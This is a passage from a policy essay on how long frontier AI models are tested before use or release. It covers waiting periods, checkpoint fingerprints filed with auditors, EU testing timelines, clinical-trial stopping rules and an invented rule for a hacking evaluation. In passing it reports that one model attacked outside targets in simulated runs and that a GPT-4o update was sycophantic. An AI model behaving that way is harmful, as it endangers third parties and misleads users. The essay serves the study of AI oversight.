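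But if a release needed approval from both the company and the government, OpenAI could still have cancelled GPT-6.1 by itself. The government's approval matters only when the company wants to go ahead, so GPT-6 Astra is the more useful test of Jackson's argument. A regulator would have had to decide whether 60 attacks in 499 simulated runs justified waiting for AISI to finish its experiments. OpenAI, which would lose sales by waiting, decided that they did not.

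Agreements with leading developers already let the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate models before release, according to NIST, the federal standards agency. But permission to evaluate a model doesn't include the power to block it. A regulator with that power would also need to run its own tests. With only the company's results, it would have judged GPT-6 Astra by the exercise in which the model never took the off-limits shortcut, and missed the one in which it attacked outside targets.

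## Waiting periods and minimum testing times

A regulator can set a minimum time that must pass before a company uses or releases a model, which prevents hasty testing without requiring the regulator to judge each model. A company can also set this minimum for itself. Either way, the testing team no longer decides how early testing can end.

A company may learn too little before a release for four reasons: its testers make stopping errors, a launch date arrives, other people bear most of the harm, or the methods are too weak to find the danger. A minimum time can fix at most the first two, and only if the team spends the time on useful tests.

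### Anthropic's six weeks and 14 days

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of making a model. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that no incident prompted the decision and that the delay could last longer if the company isn't satisfied with its progress.

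Anthropic has not yet pretrained the delayed model, so the six weeks are not testing time, although some news coverage, including *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), presented the delay as a pause in releasing a model. The company is using the six weeks to protect its models from theft and improve their alignment. It has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and is moving over 100 employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. This could help with weak methods if some of those employees build better tests, but it does not correct a stopping error or move a launch date that leaves testers too little time.

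As an experiment, Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. If the testers wrongly decide on the third day that they know enough, they still have the rest of the 14 days to change their minds before the model is used for that research. But the promise covers only this use of the model. It doesn't require anyone to test for 14 days or prevent Anthropic from cutting tests short to meet a launch date.

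### Sixty to 90 days by law

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which announced these measures, also outlines legislation with a longer wait. The legislation would bar a significantly more capable model from helping to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could extend the period substantially. The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding, though it would also leave more time for testing.

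A legal wait would still reduce the cost of testing. In the worked example, the lab weighs each week of tests against *c*, the cost of a week's delay. If the law already bars the lab from using the model for research until the wait ends, another week of tests during the wait requires only staff time and computing. Even a lab that bears a tenth of the loss then has little reason to stop testing early, though it also has little reason to search hard for a danger it would rather not find.

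Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would add a requirement that a model be publicly available for at least 90 days before it helps build its successor. This would produce more evidence before the next model is built, because users often notice problems that testers miss, as they did within two days of the sycophantic update to GPT-4o. But because the 90 days would begin only at release, a company in a hurry to build the next model would have a reason to release the current one sooner, which could reduce testing before release.

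*Beware delaying public deployment* objects to delaying public release unless the company also delays development and internal use. A company that delays only the public release can keep using the model to build a stronger one. A minimum time before launch would not affect that work.

### A fingerprint filed with an auditor

Anna Wang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes that a company may not use a checkpoint internally, except for safety testing, until X days after filing its hash with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the model's exact weights, so changing even one weight changes the hash. The auditor can therefore confirm that the checkpoint in use is the one on file without holding a copy of the model. Identifying the version matters because testing may cover a different one, as when METR tested only earlier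 checkpoints of o3.

Wang would start X at 10 days and perhaps raise it to 90, because some problems of more capable models, such as those involving swarms of agents, memory or very long tasks, take longer to bring out. The rule would apply to a model family once any of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. In an emergency, the auditor could let the company use one named checkpoint early, for instance a patched model that could counter a harmful one.

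The company could keep training during the wait. Wang considered forbidding this, but thought that companies would then save fewer checkpoints for testing and that better training methods would accumulate unused. With training allowed, the rule only creates a lag. If X is 10 and the company files a new checkpoint every day, it can always use the model it had ten days ago.

Testing that starts before internal use can catch problems that testing just before launch would miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

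A waiting period could last a fixed number of days or end when the company meets some condition. It could block internal use, public release or further training. Wang has a preferred answer to both questions, but she leaves open whether the clock should start with the first checkpoint, the final one, or any that is similar enough to the final one. Each option has a drawback. If an early checkpoint starts the clock, the team may spend the wait testing a weaker model. If only the final one counts, every late repair restarts the wait, so a company may decide not to make the repair. Wang also leaves undecided the penalty for wrongly claiming that a model isn't covered.

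The proposal would protect against stopping errors in the first X days and against internal deadlines shorter than X days. A fingerprint and a date can prove how long a company waited, but they aren't evidence of how well it tested.

### Twenty business days in Europe

Appendix 3.4 of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, describes "at least 20 business days" for testing as "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". AEF-1, a 2025 standard for evaluations, similarly describes at least 20 business days as "often necessary" for substantially novel systems.

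The European figure is not a strict minimum, since "appropriate for most" leaves room for shorter tests. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also describes the Code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it must have outside evaluators assess their models, but according to Future of Life Institute (2025), a company is exempt if it has already shown the model to be comparably safe or can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts.

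California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report on their risk assessments, but doesn't specify how many days testing must last. METR (2025) drew on both SB 53 and the European Code to write a template framework. Amodei's outline would require testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, but his 60 to 90 days apply to using a model for research, not to testing it.

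Outside evaluators have usually had much less than 20 business days. These figures come from the same list of testing timelines, which its author compiled with Claude Opus 4.6 and spot-checked:

| Model | Evaluator | Time before release |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (September 2024) | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | AISI | 8 days |
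| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |

The list covers only evaluations with published lengths, and the developers' own tests may have lasted longer. But the short periods had consequences. Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take a significant amount of time. A binding minimum of 20 business days would have helped, because Apollo knew what it wanted to do next but ran out of time.

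### What a longer wait would prevent

The worked example can show how much a minimum time would achieve. With a loss of 10,000*c*, the best length of testing is 17 weeks, and the team has a 5 percent chance each week of wrongly deciding that it knows enough. Suppose a minimum wait makes the team carry on testing through any such mistake until the wait is over:

| Minimum wait | Chance of releasing a model with an undetected dangerous ability | The same chance if the methods can't detect a third of such abilities |
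|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 4.3% |
| 2 weeks | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| 4 weeks | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| 8 weeks | 0.1% | 3.4% |
| 12 weeks | 0.04% | 3.4% |

Even a two-week wait would halve the risk from a team with good methods, because the earliest mistakes do the most damage. If the team's methods are weak, most of the risk remains however long the wait. No waiting period reduces the risk if the testers stop work on the third day and the model sits unused.

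OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a problem that more time would probably not have solved. A limited number of staff began using a model trained for long tasks internally, and they saw new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from what it had learned, and then restored limited access. Another month of the old tests could easily have missed these failures. A strict ban on internal use would have delayed their discovery, unless testers had imitated real work closely enough to cause the same failures.

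A minimum testing time works well against the pressure of a launch date, but only until the minimum has passed. If OpenAI had been required to test GPT-4o for 20 business days, it could not have launched the new version after one week. It would have had to postpone the launch or use the earlier version it had kept in reserve. But companies may plan to test for only the minimum, and the models that need the most testing would again fall furthest short of what they need. A minimum is still better than the deadlines in the drug-approval study, which set the latest date for a decision rather than the earliest.

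### Waiting for evidence instead

Anthropic has also set conditions that don't depend on a fixed length of time. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests. It had also limited internal use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

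Conditions like these make the wait as long as the problem requires. If the classifiers are good enough after one week, the lab doesn't have to wait six weeks, and if they take six months, the lab delays the release until then. The conditions also address weak methods and weak safeguards directly, which a fixed waiting period can't do.

But someone at Anthropic has to decide when the classifiers are good enough, and the company earns money once the answer is yes, so stopping errors, launch pressure and weak incentives can all return. Outsiders can easily check whether a company waited 60 days, but they can check a condition based on evidence only if the company publishes the standard beforehand and the results afterwards.

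Amodei and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, have a similar disagreement. Amodei is open to limiting the computing power that companies spend on AI research, but prefers to block the training and deployment of new models until safeguards catch up, because that would give companies a reason to build safer technology. In the group's response, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) sees more promise in limiting computing power. Lifland agrees that governments should be able to block a model, but thinks the science of risk assessment is so immature that they would have to make contested judgement calls.

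A company can require both a minimum testing time and results that meet a standard it set in advance. Medical researchers have long experience with standards set in advance.

### Five looks at a clinical trial

Researchers running a clinical trial usually write down beforehand when they will look at the data and what result would end the trial early. They do this because the more often they look, the more likely they are to mistake a chance result for a real effect.

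Suppose a drug does nothing. If the researchers test the data once, at the usual 5 percent level, they have a 5 percent chance of concluding that the drug has an effect. If they test five times as the data accumulate, and stop the first time a result is significant at that level, the chance rises to about 14 percent. This is lower than the 23 percent they would get from five independent tests, because each test includes the data from the earlier ones.

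The remedy is to require stronger evidence at each look. The statistician Stuart Pocock's method tests all five looks at about the 1.6 percent level, which brings the total back to 5 percent. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's method uses an extremely strict threshold at first and loosens it later. At the first look, the trial stops only for a result that a useless drug would produce about once in 200,000 trials. By the last look, the level is about 4 percent.

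In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the serious mistake is to declare a dangerous model safe. A team that checks the scores every week and stops as soon as they seem reassuring has several chances to be misled by random variation. A rule like O'Brien and Fleming's would make it almost impossible to declare the model safe in the first week, but only difficult in the last. This suits the worked example, where the earliest mistaken stops cause most of the risk.

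Clinical trials offer two more ideas. Researchers often accept weaker evidence to stop a trial for harm than to stop it for success. In many large trials, an independent committee sees the early results but the people running the trial do not, so those who most hope the drug works don't decide when to stop.

The comparison is limited because a trial measures something fixed, such as deaths within a year, whereas testers of an AI model keep finding better prompts and tools. A written rule for AI testing has to allow better methods without letting anyone lower the standard.

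### A written rule for a hacking test

Such a rule would specify the question, the version of the model, the minimum effort, the results that end testing, who decides, and what happens if the answer is still unclear. An invented example for a hacking test, which the company writes before anyone sees a result, might read:

- The question is whether the model can break into any of ten well-protected systems without human help.
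- The team files the fingerprint of the version it tests. If later training could have added abilities, testing starts again.
- The model gets at least 60 attempts at each system, with at least 50 million tokens per attempt and two different scaffolds.
- One confirmed break-in ends the test, and the company applies its strongest safeguards.
- The team can give an all-clear after four weeks at the earliest. Every attempt must have failed, and new prompts and tools tried in the last two weeks must not have brought the model closer to success.
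- If the answer is still unclear after ten weeks, the company treats the model as dangerous.
- The head of testing and an outside evaluator must both agree to an all-clear.
- Once results start to arrive, the company can make the rule stricter but not looser.

If the model fails all 60 attempts at a system, the team can be 95 percent confident that its success rate on that system is below 5 percent. At the average price AISI paid on its own hacking tasks, the full 600 attempts would cost about $6,000, though harder targets would cost more. Astra first needed 29 hours to break into a browser. Sixty attempts of that length would take little more than a day if run in parallel, compared with ten weeks if run one after another.

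The four-week minimum protects against errors from stopping early and pressure from launch dates, and the second signature protects against errors that the two people don't share. Requiring many long attempts and recent improvements in method reduces the risk from weak elicitation, though it can't reveal a danger that none of the ten systems tests for. Treating an unclear result as dangerous puts the burden of doubt on the company, as Anthropic's policy did with Claude Opus 4. This partly corrects the incentives of a company that would bear little of the harm. The auditor who receives the fingerprint should also receive the rule, so that the company isn't free to drop it when it becomes inconvenient.

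### Rivals, customers and a delay of two or three days

A company that waits alone may lose its lead to one that doesn't, and if that rival is less careful, the wait could leave the public worse off. In the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A law requiring the wait would remove this objection among American companies but not between countries.

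Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its rivals do, and he finds 14 days absurdly short. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7 percent at the opening after the announcement, though other news may have contributed.

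Critics also doubt that these waits slow AI down much. By Lifland's estimate, the six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the company loses much less than six weeks of progress. Waiting periods that apply to every new model do more. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculated their effect on the arrival of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability:

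| Wait before research use | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60 to 90 for Lifland) | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

Both sets of figures come from the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland also calls his own figures highly uncertain. Gould and Bostock explain that the waits achieve so little because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly less capable than the new one.

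That is a serious objection to waiting periods as a way of slowing AI, but it is closer to an argument for using them to allow more testing. If researchers lose little by using a slightly older model, then *c* is small and longer tests are easier to justify, as they were when OpenAI could fall back on an earlier version of GPT-4o.

Delaying a public release does more harm, because customers have to do without the new model. A minimum that applied to every update would also hold up small improvements and repairs, and legally require labs to over-test minor releases. Wang's proposal avoids most of this by covering only models substantially more capable than the last. But it would probably have exempted the sycophantic update to GPT-4o.
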